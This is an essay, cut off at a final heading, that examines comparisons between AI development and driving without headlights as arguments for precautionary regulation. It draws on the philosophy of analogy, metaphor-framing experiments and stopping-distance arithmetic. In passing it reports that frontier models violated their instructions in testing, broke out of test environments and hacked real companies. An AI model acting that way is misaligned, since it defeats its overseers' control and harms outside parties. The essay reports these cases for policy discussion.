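# Driving without headlights: comparisons between AI development and hazardous industries as arguments for precautionary regulation

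## The comparison and the people who make it

Scientists, executives and newspaper columnists often compare the development of artificial intelligence to driving fast without being able to see. Most of them use the comparison to argue that AI companies should slow down, or that governments should regulate AI as they regulate aircraft, reactors, medicines and cars. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, is one of its most persistent users. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind present-day AI.

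Bengio gave one version of the comparison in a talk at the ALL IN conference in Montreal, reported in October 2024 in *AI development is like speeding in a car* (Lowey, 2024). A car is on a winding mountain road in fog. The road ahead may be straight, or there may be a sharp bend and a precipice, and nobody has the evidence to say which. Companies are racing ahead anyway, and Bengio expected countries to do the same. Since nobody knows whether human-level AI is a few years or decades away, Bengio argued that governments should follow the precautionary principle. Versions of this principle differ, but they hold that a lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify leaving a serious threat unaddressed. For Bengio, some outcomes are so bad that even a small chance of them is reason enough to insist on safe systems.

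In May 2025, Bengio published a more detailed version of the comparison, with a different recommendation. His TIME essay, *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* (Bengio, 2025), describes a car carrying the reader's family along a road without signposts or guardrails. About half of the essay then describes Scientist AI, a research programme to build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals in the world. The system would check actions proposed by more autonomous AI systems and block any whose estimated risk passed a set threshold. Bengio calls this "headlights and guardrails on the winding road ahead".

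Bengio draws two remedies from the same picture. Talking to the journalist Turner in *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don’t regulate AI*, he separated a political answer to the fog (slow down if you are not sure) from a technical one (find ways to see through it, and perhaps fit the vehicle with safeguards). The two are compatible, but a reader could accept every detail of the mountain road and conclude that the world needs better technical research and no new law.

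Bengio's later retelling in *Introducing LawZero*, the announcement of a non-profit that will pursue the research programme, adds details that a lawmaker would care about more than the fog. It places an incredible prize at the top of the mountain and blames competition between companies and countries for the speed. The passengers now include Bengio's children, grandchild and students. A driver alone on an empty road risks only their own life, but passengers have a claim on how fast the car goes.

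### Frontier AI and precautionary regulation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer, so nobody can list in advance everything people will use it for. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of frontier models that violated their instructions during testing and in some cases broke out of the test environment and hacked real companies. Those reports are part of why the driving comparison became so common in 2026.

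Precautionary regulation restricts or licenses an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm. The alternative is to let the activity go ahead and deal with any damage later, through courts or new laws. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes precautionary rules for AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He considers cars, aeroplanes and drugs the best analogy for AI at its present stage, and wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified outside party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's release without waiting for it to harm anyone.

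Amodei did not always want this. According to the same essay, Anthropic thought in 2023 and 2024 that it was too early for binding rules, because nobody could yet tell what form the risks would take and a law written in advance would probably have missed the important ones. The company asked only that developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. This history is awkward for the driving comparison, because the difficulty of foreseeing risks, which legislators faced too, was then a reason to delay regulation.

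### What is wrong with the car

Many other writers have compared AI to a vehicle, but they disagree about what is wrong with the vehicle. The disagreement has practical consequences because a remedy for one fault, such as adding headlights, may not fix another, such as missing brakes.

Bengio's complaint is that we can't see ahead. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) has a variant in which a cable car stands at the top of a steep hill in San Francisco, and nobody can see where the tracks lead beyond the bottom or whether anything blocks them. The column asks whether you would release the brakes and answers that of course you wouldn't. That answer is easier to give than it is on Bengio's mountain road, because the cable car is standing still and nothing is lost by leaving it there. AI development is already moving and already useful, so the mountain road is the fairer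 comparison.

If the problem is that the driver can't see, the remedy is to improve visibility and slow down until it improves. For AI, improving visibility can mean research of Bengio's kind or giving the authorities more information. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, proposed disclosure rules, monitoring and whistleblower protection so that regulators could see what developers were doing. The aviation phrase "flying blind" expresses the same complaint.

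At the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok in October 2026, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, likened AI to a Formula 1 car that might fly off the track and kill people, and asked how to put up barriers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, thought this comparison too mild. According to KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026), he replied that it was "Formula 1 at night without maybe brakes in the cars", and added that the toys he buys for his children are more regulated than the superintelligence he works on.

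The remark combines two problems. The driver cannot see well at night, which headlights would fix, but without brakes he may still hit a wall that he can see. Clark's proposals that week mostly concerned the second problem. Infobae's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026) reports that he asked the industry to develop "braking technologies" and to share them for as long as no common regulation exists. A month earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the leading companies work out a coordinated way to pause development, which would be a direct form of braking. But Clark did not think companies should make these decisions alone, and The Standard reports his complaint that the car is roaring round while nobody seems to want to put up a guardrail.

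A third group of writers compares AI development to a car that nobody is steering. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces the next AI systems. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in Common Dreams in 2026 that this is like taking our hands off the wheel while slamming the accelerator. Krueger had helped to interview 25 leading AI researchers, a small but well-informed group, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. He proposes an indefinite global pause in order to brake, pull over, and work out where to go.

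Amodei shares much of Krueger's diagnosis but rejects a full stop, and neither position follows from the comparison with driving. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that AI self-improvement had been speeding up the field since roughly that summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called this the most treacherous stretch of the journey and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that builds AI. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Krueger answers that the United States and China should cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to avoid nuclear disaster.

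Other critics blame the leaders of AI companies. Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* compares them to drunk drivers and therefore calls for criminal penalties.

Other complaints concern what happens to everyone else in a crash. Georgieva's barriers and Bengio's guardrails belong here. QOSHE's *Without effective regulation of AI, society is facing a head-on collision* (2026) describes a technology that accelerates before anyone has fitted it with brakes or seatbelts. Unlike the other remedies, barriers and seatbelts reduce the harm from a crash without requiring a slower car or a better view. The closest equivalent in AI is work on whatever a misused or runaway system would hit. For example, Krueger's column recounts how US banks hurried to close the holes in their own systems when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and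 exploit software flaws by itself. A society could do a great deal of this work without telling any AI company to slow down.

*It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, a 2026 Financial Times column, describes humanity speeding along a highway at 300 miles an hour in an autonomous vehicle without seatbelts or headlights. The image, which covers sight, steering and protection, is as frightening as any in this literature, but the column recommends nothing on the basis of it. It predicts that regulation will not come and ends with "We'll see what happens". It argues that societies take decades to notice what a new technology does to them, and longer to act. Its examples are a scientist's demonstration in 1856 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet and the research in the 1950s showing that cigarettes cause cancer. It adds that voters mostly meet AI as consumers, and that companies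 fight whatever rules anyone proposes.

### The argument in five premises

If the same sort of picture can accompany a research programme, a speed limit, a global pause, prison sentences or a shrug, then the picture cannot be doing all the work. Something else has to carry a reader from the foggy road to a public authority with the power to say no. Set out in full, the argument for precautionary regulation needs these premises:

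1. An operator who cannot see hazards in time to stop should slow down.
2. Frontier AI developers cannot see the hazards of their work in time.
3. The harm could be irrecoverable, and it would fall on people who did not agree to the risk.
4. Developers will not slow down enough unaided.
5. When premises 1 to 4 hold, public authority should set limits before anyone has shown harm.

Together, these five premises imply that public authorities should set limits on frontier AI now. The conclusion depends on all five, but the image of the car supplies only the first. Premise 1 is obvious to anyone who has driven in fog, which makes the comparison persuasive. Readers may then accept the other four premises without examining them.

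Premise 2 is a claim about laboratories, so facts about roads cannot support or refute it. Much of the public case for it is testimony from insiders. The Financial Times column quotes the admission by Amodei, a chief executive, that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". This does not establish the premise, since most drivers do not understand how their engines work but can still see a lorry ahead. The argument requires that developers would fail to detect a danger early enough to act on it, which is a narrower claim and needs its own evidence. Salon's column also raises the suspicion that talk of world-ending products flatters the companies and attracts investors. That suspicion cannot show that the warnings are false, but it is a reason to look for evidence that does not depend on the companies' word.

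Premise 3 makes claims about the size of the harm and about consent. Irrecoverable harm is harm so large or lasting that nobody can repair it, compensate the victims or learn from it in time. If AI accidents were repairable, there would be a good case for letting them happen, making the companies pay and improving the product. Some people inside the industry fear much worse. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 accusing that company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", a phrase that also raises the issue of consent. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher who stayed, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

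This premise also draws the sharpest dissent. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, prefers to compare AI to the turbojet. He considers the fear of an AI takeover overblown and centralized control of the technology the greater danger, according to TVW's summary. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* likewise argues that AI is more likely to avert threats to humanity than to cause one. Yet it also calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems, citing railways, cars and aviation as precedents. A person can therefore reject the prediction of catastrophe and still want a regulator, but would need a different argument from the one above and would probably end up with milder rules.

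Premise 4 concerns incentives. Bengio told the Montreal audience that without government guardrails the advantage goes to "the people with less ethics", however good a particular business leader's values may be. Amodei also describes a commercial race to the bottom, and says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Anthropic's unilateral commitment to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have is some evidence on the other side. But the premise includes the word "enough", and one company's inspection arrangements do not slow its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts the account of the race and asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, given that Amodei's own company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

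Premise 5 is a principle about government, and without it the argument would end in advice to companies. A person could accept all the earlier premises and still reject this one. In his June essay, Amodei concedes the old objection that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Some of the sceptics in TVW's account fear that rules would favour the largest companies over smaller ones. The US government has so far declined to act on anything like premise 5. Developers let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release under a voluntary arrangement, and President Trump has signed orders to limit what the states may require.

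## What makes an argument from analogy strong or weak

A comparison can help readers understand a claim or give them a reason to believe it. Bengio's mountain road mostly helps readers understand. Amodei goes further and argues that because AI is like aircraft, it needs rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. This is an argument from analogy: because two things are alike in some respects, what is true of one is probably true of the other. Philosophers call the familiar thing the source and the thing under discussion the target. Here the sources are night driving and aviation, and the target is AI development.

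Nobody has found an acceptable general rule for distinguishing good analogical arguments from bad ones, according to Paul Bartha's entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But philosophers have worked out why many such arguments fail, and their tests are useful here.

### Likeness and cause

The simplest way to judge an argument from analogy is to count similarities. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, get their light from it and rotate, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill later held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion.

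Judging an analogy by the number of matching features would allow bad arguments through. Peter Achinstein pointed out that the relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Horizontal relations run across the table and are the likenesses, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations run down a column and connect the features of one thing to each other, for example by cause and effect. Counting likenesses leaves out these vertical relations. Reid's list has plenty of horizontal relations, but it doesn't explain how having a moon or spinning on an axis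 helps to produce life.

Hesse required that the vertical relations in the source, meaning those between its own properties, be causal, and that the target not be known to lack any essential property of the source. For example, physicists once modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. The analogy failed Hesse's standard once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

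According to the encyclopedia entry, both requirements are too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. Points were known to attract the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and lightning shared twelve features with that fluid. Franklin knew of no causal link between those features and the attraction. Whether a difference is essential also depends on the conclusion. A box has one more dimension than a rectangle, but the fact that a square encloses the most area of any rectangle with a given perimeter correctly suggests that a cube encloses the most volume of any box with a given surface area.

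In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. By this definition, the driving comparison can hold even though a data centre looks nothing like a car. In Gentner's earlier theory, an analogy is better the more it carries over a connected system of relations rather than isolated facts.

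Structural similarity can also mislead, because a closer match can make for a weaker inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. But cold makes life less likely, so ancient Mars was probably more hospitable.

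Bartha proposes two tests based on the vertical relations, which are the connections between features within the source or within the target. The first, *prior association*, requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature that the argument attributes to the target. The second, *potential for generalization*, requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference, meaning one that would break that connection.

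British judges in the 1930s drew analogies between negligence cases based on whether the victim could have discovered the danger. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could foresee harm from carelessness, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. But a court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew of its defects. The courts thus treated the lift like the ginger beer rather than the crane, even though lifts and cranes are both lifting machines.

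### Bartha's tests applied to the headlights

Poor visibility causes crashes because a car keeps moving while the driver reacts and brakes. If the car needs more road to stop than the driver can see, it may hit something the driver notices too late. Poor visibility does no harm by itself, since a parked car in fog cannot run into anything. The table sets out this causal relation, what would have to correspond to it in AI, and what would break the correspondence.

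| In driving | What would have to hold in AI | What would break the match |
|---|---|---|
| The driver sees an obstacle only from a certain distance | Developers detect a dangerous ability or tendency only shortly before it causes harm | Tests give reliable warning long in advance |
| The car travels on between the sighting and the stop | Development or use continues between the warning and an effective halt | Developers can stop or withdraw a model almost at once |
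| Lower speed shortens the stopping distance | A slower pace leaves more time to act on a warning | A slower pace brings neither better warning nor more time |
| Hitting the obstacle wrecks the car | Meeting the hazard unprepared causes grave harm | The harm is small or easy to repair |

The headlights argument easily passes the test of prior association because people understand how darkness, speed and stopping distance combine to cause a crash. The claims about AI in the middle column still need support, since any of them could be false. Each entry in the right column, if true, is a critical difference between driving and AI development.

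Of the five premises set out earlier, premise 2, that developers cannot see hazards in time, covers the first two rows of that column, and premise 3, that the harm could be irrecoverable, covers the last. No premise covers the third row. Premise 1, that an operator who cannot see far enough should slow down, assumes that slowing down helps. Mechanics guarantees this for a car, but someone has to show it for AI. If developers can learn about some hazards only by building the models that have them, a slower pace may delay both the danger and its discovery. The argument therefore also needs the factual claim that slowing AI development helps, which its defenders usually leave unstated.

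The table also shows why some popular similarities do not by themselves strengthen the analogy. AI is often said to be fast, like a car, but speed matters only where it means that models gain more ability, or spread further, between a warning and a halt. A model that answers questions in half the time is no harder to stop, and neither is a company whose revenue doubles. Novelty likewise matters only where it shortens the warning. An unfamiliar road is more dangerous than a familiar one because the driver cannot anticipate the bends, but a new car stops at least as well as an old one. A list of ten similarities between AI and a speeding car may therefore contain only one distinct reason, or none.

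John Norton, a philosopher of science, holds that no general principle makes arguments from analogy work and that each depends on particular facts. When Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing sunlight, he inferred that the moon has mountains. His inference depended on the fact that shadows form there as they do on Earth. If Norton is right, one might wonder whether the argument for regulating AI needs the comparison to driving without headlights. Bartha (2020), in a reply to Norton, agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy. The encyclopedia entry objects that the fact linking the two things compared is often unclear, so Norton's account offers little help in judging an argument.

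The linking fact in the headlights analogy is that any process that keeps running for a while after someone decides to stop it needs at least that much warning. This rule applies to cars, ships and chemical reactions. If it also applies to AI development, the argument can rely on the rule directly and doesn't need the comparison with cars. Aristotle described a similar pattern. His example generalizes from another war that wars against neighbours are an evil, then concludes that the Athenians should not fight the Thebans. Premise 1 is already general in this way because it refers to an operator rather than a driver. A critic therefore needs to deny the rule, or deny that it applies to AI development, rather than point out physical differences between AI and cars.

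Douglas Walton, who studied how people argue in practice, offers three questions for testing any argument from analogy. The first is whether differences between the cases undermine the similarity, which the table's right-hand column covers. Another is whether the conclusion is right even in the source case. The headlights argument passes that test, because hardly anyone doubts that a driver in fog should slow down.

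Walton's remaining question, whether another similar case points to a different conclusion, is harder to deal with. LeCun's turbojet may be such a case. Asking whether AI resembles a jet engine more than a car in fog would not help, since that would return us to counting similarities. The turbojet comparison has to meet the same standard as the headlights comparison. Its defenders should say what made jet engines safe and give some reason to think the same thing is at work in AI. If they can't, the comparison illustrates a more optimistic view without supporting it.

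### Illustration and evidence

Even a good analogy may support only a modest conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who call a hypothesis plausible may mean that it has a certain probability, or only that it deserves further investigation.

An analogy can be a good reason to test a hypothesis and still be too weak to replace the test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds meant to relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Franklin likewise wrote "Let the experiment be made" after listing the resemblances between lightning and electricity.

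By this standard, the headlights argument is a good reason to ask whether developers get enough warning of dangers to act on them, but it doesn't answer that question. Some defenders of precaution would reply that when the stakes are high enough, a serious possibility of harm is all a regulator needs. They may be right, but their reply depends on the size of the stakes and on a principle about risk, and the comparison with driving isn't evidence for either.

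A rough way to tell whether an analogy is illustration or evidence is to remove it and check whether the argument loses a reason. Without the mountain road comparison, Bengio's case for a research programme on safer AI would be less vivid but just as strong. If a writer argues only that society regulates cars and should therefore regulate AI, removing the comparison removes the only reason given.

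### Uses that do not need close likeness

Some researchers think that critics ask too much of analogies. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, argues this about the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Critics often reject that comparison because the two differ so much. AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, and software is harder to detect than uranium.

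Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that explicitly draw on nuclear history, strategy or regulation to learn something about governing AI. She ran keyword searches of two academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web, screened the titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She left out works that made no recommendation about AI or said too little about any nuclear case. The remaining works fall into four problem areas:

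- **Early development.** These works study the first years of a transformative technology. Toby Ord, for instance, describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them a long lead at the end.
- **International security.** One proposal adapts the doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Rival states would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening each other's AI infrastructure.
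- **International institutions and agreements.** Many authors discuss a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of them stress how hard it would be to monitor software as inspectors monitor nuclear material.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** This newer group of works looks to nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance for ways to oversee developers.

Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear comparison is useful for more than supplying a policy to copy. It provides concepts for describing competition between states, such as the theory of deterrence, and warnings about approaches that failed. It also makes bold proposals respectable, because serious people once considered equally bold ones. In the 1940s, for example, an official American report proposed giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. According to Hatz, none of these uses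 requires close similarity, and differences can even be instructive, as when they show why a policy that worked for reactors would fail for AI.

This is a reasonable defence of reading nuclear history, and part of it also applies to the comparison with driving. Discussions of AI are often vague about the time between a warning and an effective halt, and "stopping distance" is a helpful name for it. The phrase can be useful even if AI turns out to have a short stopping distance.

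The defence of warnings is less secure, because a historical warning against a policy is still an argument from analogy. Predicting that a policy which worked for reactors would fail for AI requires knowing a critical difference between the two, but a past failure is only a guide if its cause is present again. Ord's lesson about secrecy depends on AI laboratories leaking for roughly the same reasons that Los Alamos did. That may well be true, but it is the kind of causal similarity that Bartha's tests require.

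An analogy's value for these three uses doesn't make it good grounds for a rule, and Hatz doesn't claim that it does. She contrasts the three uses with direct policy transfer, which she accepts would require close similarity. Someone who says "we license aircraft, so we should license AI models" is attempting a transfer, and pointing out that aviation also supplies useful vocabulary wouldn't answer a critic of that argument. Of the works Hatz reviews, those on domestic regulation come closest to the headlights argument, and they usually recommend adapting an oversight system, not copying it. Adapting a system well requires knowing which of its parts made it work.

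That is also hard to establish from history. Hatz reports that Ord notes we cannot directly observe what would have happened otherwise, and that other authors worry about drawing lessons from a single case. The review maps what scholars have concluded from nuclear history, but we cannot tell from it how often they were right.

### How comparisons steer policy

A comparison may influence what governments do whether or not it is logically sound. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…*, a review of the literature on metaphors and technology policy for the Institute for Law & AI. He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, an adviser) or what side effects it has (a pollutant). The list includes the internal combustion engine but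 not a car in fog. One likely reason is that the listed analogies describe AI itself, while the driving analogy describes the people building it.

Maas identifies five stages at which a metaphor can have an effect:

1. It can attract engineers and investors to a technology. Talk of the electric vehicle as a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped to keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its electric car.
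2. It can influence which academic disciplines study the technology, and with what methods.
3. It can put an issue on the political agenda or keep it off. Campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines benefited from vivid descriptions of the injuries, while the phrase "killer robots" has been less effective.
4. It can make some policy tools seem more natural than others.
5. It can affect how legislators and courts treat the technology. In copyright cases, artists have called image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others compare them to an art inspector who takes measurements of pictures and keeps no copies.

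The fourth stage matters most for comparisons with cars. If policymakers think of AI as a product, product safety law seems to fit, and Maas warns that such law may overlook risks that arise during development. A car can stand for AI either as a product that a factory must make safe before sale or as a moving vehicle whose driver must obey a speed limit. The headlights image uses the second sense and so directs attention to the pace of development, while Amodei's comparison with certified aircraft directs attention to the finished model at release. The two comparisons can support quite different laws, although people often mention them together.

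Maas's cases leave some doubt about how much effect the metaphors themselves had. He reports, for example, that the US military spoke of "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and that this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The word may have helped bring the command about, or officials who already wanted a larger role in computer security may have chosen a word that suited them. It is rarely possible to tell which from historical cases, which is a reason to look at experiments.

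Maas also says that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems true of metaphors but not of the arguments that use them. For example, an argument that AI development is like driving without headlights depends on the claim that developers would get too little warning to stop, which is either true or false.

### Whether metaphors change minds

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy concern crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting the city, but both gave the same statistics. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of the students who read the beast version favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, over social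 reform, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer, while most cited the statistics.

In a further experiment, the reports differed in only one word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was similar, at 71% to 54%. The gap disappeared when readers instead supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. In another version, readers chose which aspect of the problem to investigate. The metaphor affected their choice when it came at the start of the report but not at the end. The researchers inferred that a metaphor works by organizing the information that follows. Their 2013 paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported that the metaphors influenced even readers who could not remember them.

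Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers could not reproduce the effect in the four experiments they reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and in two of the experiments they also recorded people's preferences before reading. The choice of metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments, but reading about crime did. In the Dutch experiment, the average preference for enforcement rose from 1.16 to 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2, whichever version people had read.

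The first three of these experiments had about 250 participants each, which gave them little chance of detecting a small effect. The fourth had 1,026, enough for a good chance of detecting one, but found none. Its average scores were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the plain problem.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky, the original researchers, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that public opinion had moved. They focused on one policy option, neighbourhood watch programmes, which people had rated 59 in 2011 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). A new sample rated it 37 in 2014. When the researchers reclassified the option as reform, the effect of the metaphor reappeared in both their new data and the largest of the Steen experiments.

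Reclassifying answers after a failed replication invites suspicion, and the 2011 rating came from only 35 people. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a new experiment with 521 participants that left out the disputed option, and again reported an effect. A one-word metaphor can probably shift some people's preferences a little, but the effect seems fragile enough to depend on how researchers sort the answers. Some writers on AI policy suggest a much larger effect. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, for example, describes well-chosen metaphors as "highly persuasive" and cites the crime research among the evidence.

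These experiments may also be a poor guide to a comparison as elaborate as Bengio's. In their meta-analysis, *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis distinguish metaphors carried by individual words from those carried by a whole concept, and note that earlier overviews had mostly covered the first kind. Bengio's mountain road, with fog, a precipice and the driver's grandchild on board, is much more than a single word, and it is more frightening than most laboratory material. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a systematic review, found that the metaphors studied by analysts of political discourse are typically more negative and extreme than those used in experiments.

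*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Of the 815 American participants, 718 answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about either chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems. Some versions said that nobody understands how the models "think", and others that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. On 12 of 13 measures, the combined results favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. The remaining measure was inconclusive.

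The other 97 participants read articles about the dangers of AI, and some of their opinions did change. They took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a real change than no change. Views on who is responsible for harm caused by AI mostly stayed the same, and the results on loss of human control were inconclusive.

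The finding on safety testing is relevant because doubts about testing are close to premise 2, but it is the weaker of the two findings. The researchers compared this group only with its own earlier answers, and they asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so some of the change could come from the questions. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times. The articles also mixed arguments, predictions and comparisons, including one between AI and the power of nuclear weapons, so the experiment cannot show which of these changed people's answers.

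None of these experiments tested the headlights image. A direct test would give every reader the same facts about what AI developers can detect and how quickly they can stop. Some readers would also see AI development compared to driving on a foggy road, others would see it compared to a turbojet, and a control group would see no comparison. If only the foggy road comparison raised support for a speed limit on AI, it would have done so without giving readers any new facts about AI.

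## How fast is safe when you cannot see far

According to premise 1, an operator who cannot see hazards in time to stop should slow down. Road law has much the same rule. Ohio's traffic code forbids driving too fast to stop within "the assured clear distance ahead", and Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. The rule sets no fixed speed, so on the same road it might permit 60 mph on a clear afternoon and 20 mph in fog. Drivers who break it at night are overdriving their headlights, which means they are going too fast to stop before reaching an obstacle once it enters the beam.

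### Stopping distance and sight

A car travels at full speed while the driver notices an obstacle and reaches for the brake, and then travels further while the brakes slow it down. The total stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the driver's reaction time and a the rate at which the brakes reduce the speed. Doubling the speed doubles the first part and quadruples the second.

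Suppose the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, and the headlights show 60 m of road. At 60 mph (26.8 m/s), the car travels just over 40 m before the brakes engage and just over 51 m afterwards, nearly 92 m in all. If the driver first sees a stationary object at 60 m, the car will hit it at about 47 mph.

These are round figures, and official ones differ in both directions. The Highway Code gives a stopping distance of 73 m from 60 mph, assuming a reaction time of about two-thirds of a second. American highway engineers allow 2.5 seconds for reaction and assume much gentler braking, at 3.4 m/s². The manual for US commercial drivers puts headlight range at about 250 feet (76 m) on low beam and 350 to 500 feet (107 to 152 m) on high beam. Using the Highway Code's stopping distance, the more favourable of the two, a car doing 60 mph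 on low beam stops with 3 m to spare.

| Lit road | Reaction time | Braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.5 s | 7 m/s² | 20 m/s (45 mph) |
| 120 m | 1.5 s | 7 m/s² | 32 m/s (71 mph) |
| 60 m | 0.75 s | 7 m/s² | 24 m/s (54 mph) |
| 60 m | 2.5 s | 3.4 m/s² | 13 m/s (30 mph) |

Safety therefore depends on how the car's stopping distance compares with how far the driver can see. A driver can be safer by slowing down, seeing further or braking better. Premise 1 includes only the first of these, but a driver with good enough headlights does not need to slow down.

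But slowing down is the only one of these remedies that a driver can use at once, which is a good reason to start with it. To stop from 60 mph within 60 m by stronger braking alone, the car would have to slow at about 18 m/s², nearly twice the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary tyres can manage. The driver also can't fit better headlights while the car is moving.

Most people who drive too fast to stop within the range of their headlights get home safely, because the road is usually empty. We can therefore learn little from their safety record about whether they could have stopped for an obstacle.

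### From distance to delay

AI development covers no distance, so the comparison needs something else to measure. One candidate is how much a dangerous capability grows while people are still finding out about it and responding. If the capability doubles every D months, and detecting a hazard and acting on it takes T months, the capability grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(T/D)

During an eight-month delay, a quantity that doubles every four months becomes 4 times as large. If it doubles every two months, it becomes 16 times as large. These numbers are illustrative, but faster doubling can make a response that was once quick enough too slow, even if nobody has become slower or more careless.

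Suppose that tests can first detect a capability at some level, and that it causes grave harm at M times that level. M then corresponds to how far the driver can see. Developers act in time only if the capability grows by a factor of less than M during their delay, which means 2^(T/D) must be less than M, where T is the delay and D is the doubling time. If M is 8, there are three doublings between the first possible warning and the harm. An eight-month delay is then acceptable if the doubling time is four months, which gives developers twelve months to act, but too long if it is two months, which gives them six.

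Slowing down raises D. Seeing further, through better tests that catch the capability in a weaker form, raises M. Braking better, by deciding faster and having the means to stop, shortens T.

### What the measured doubling times mean

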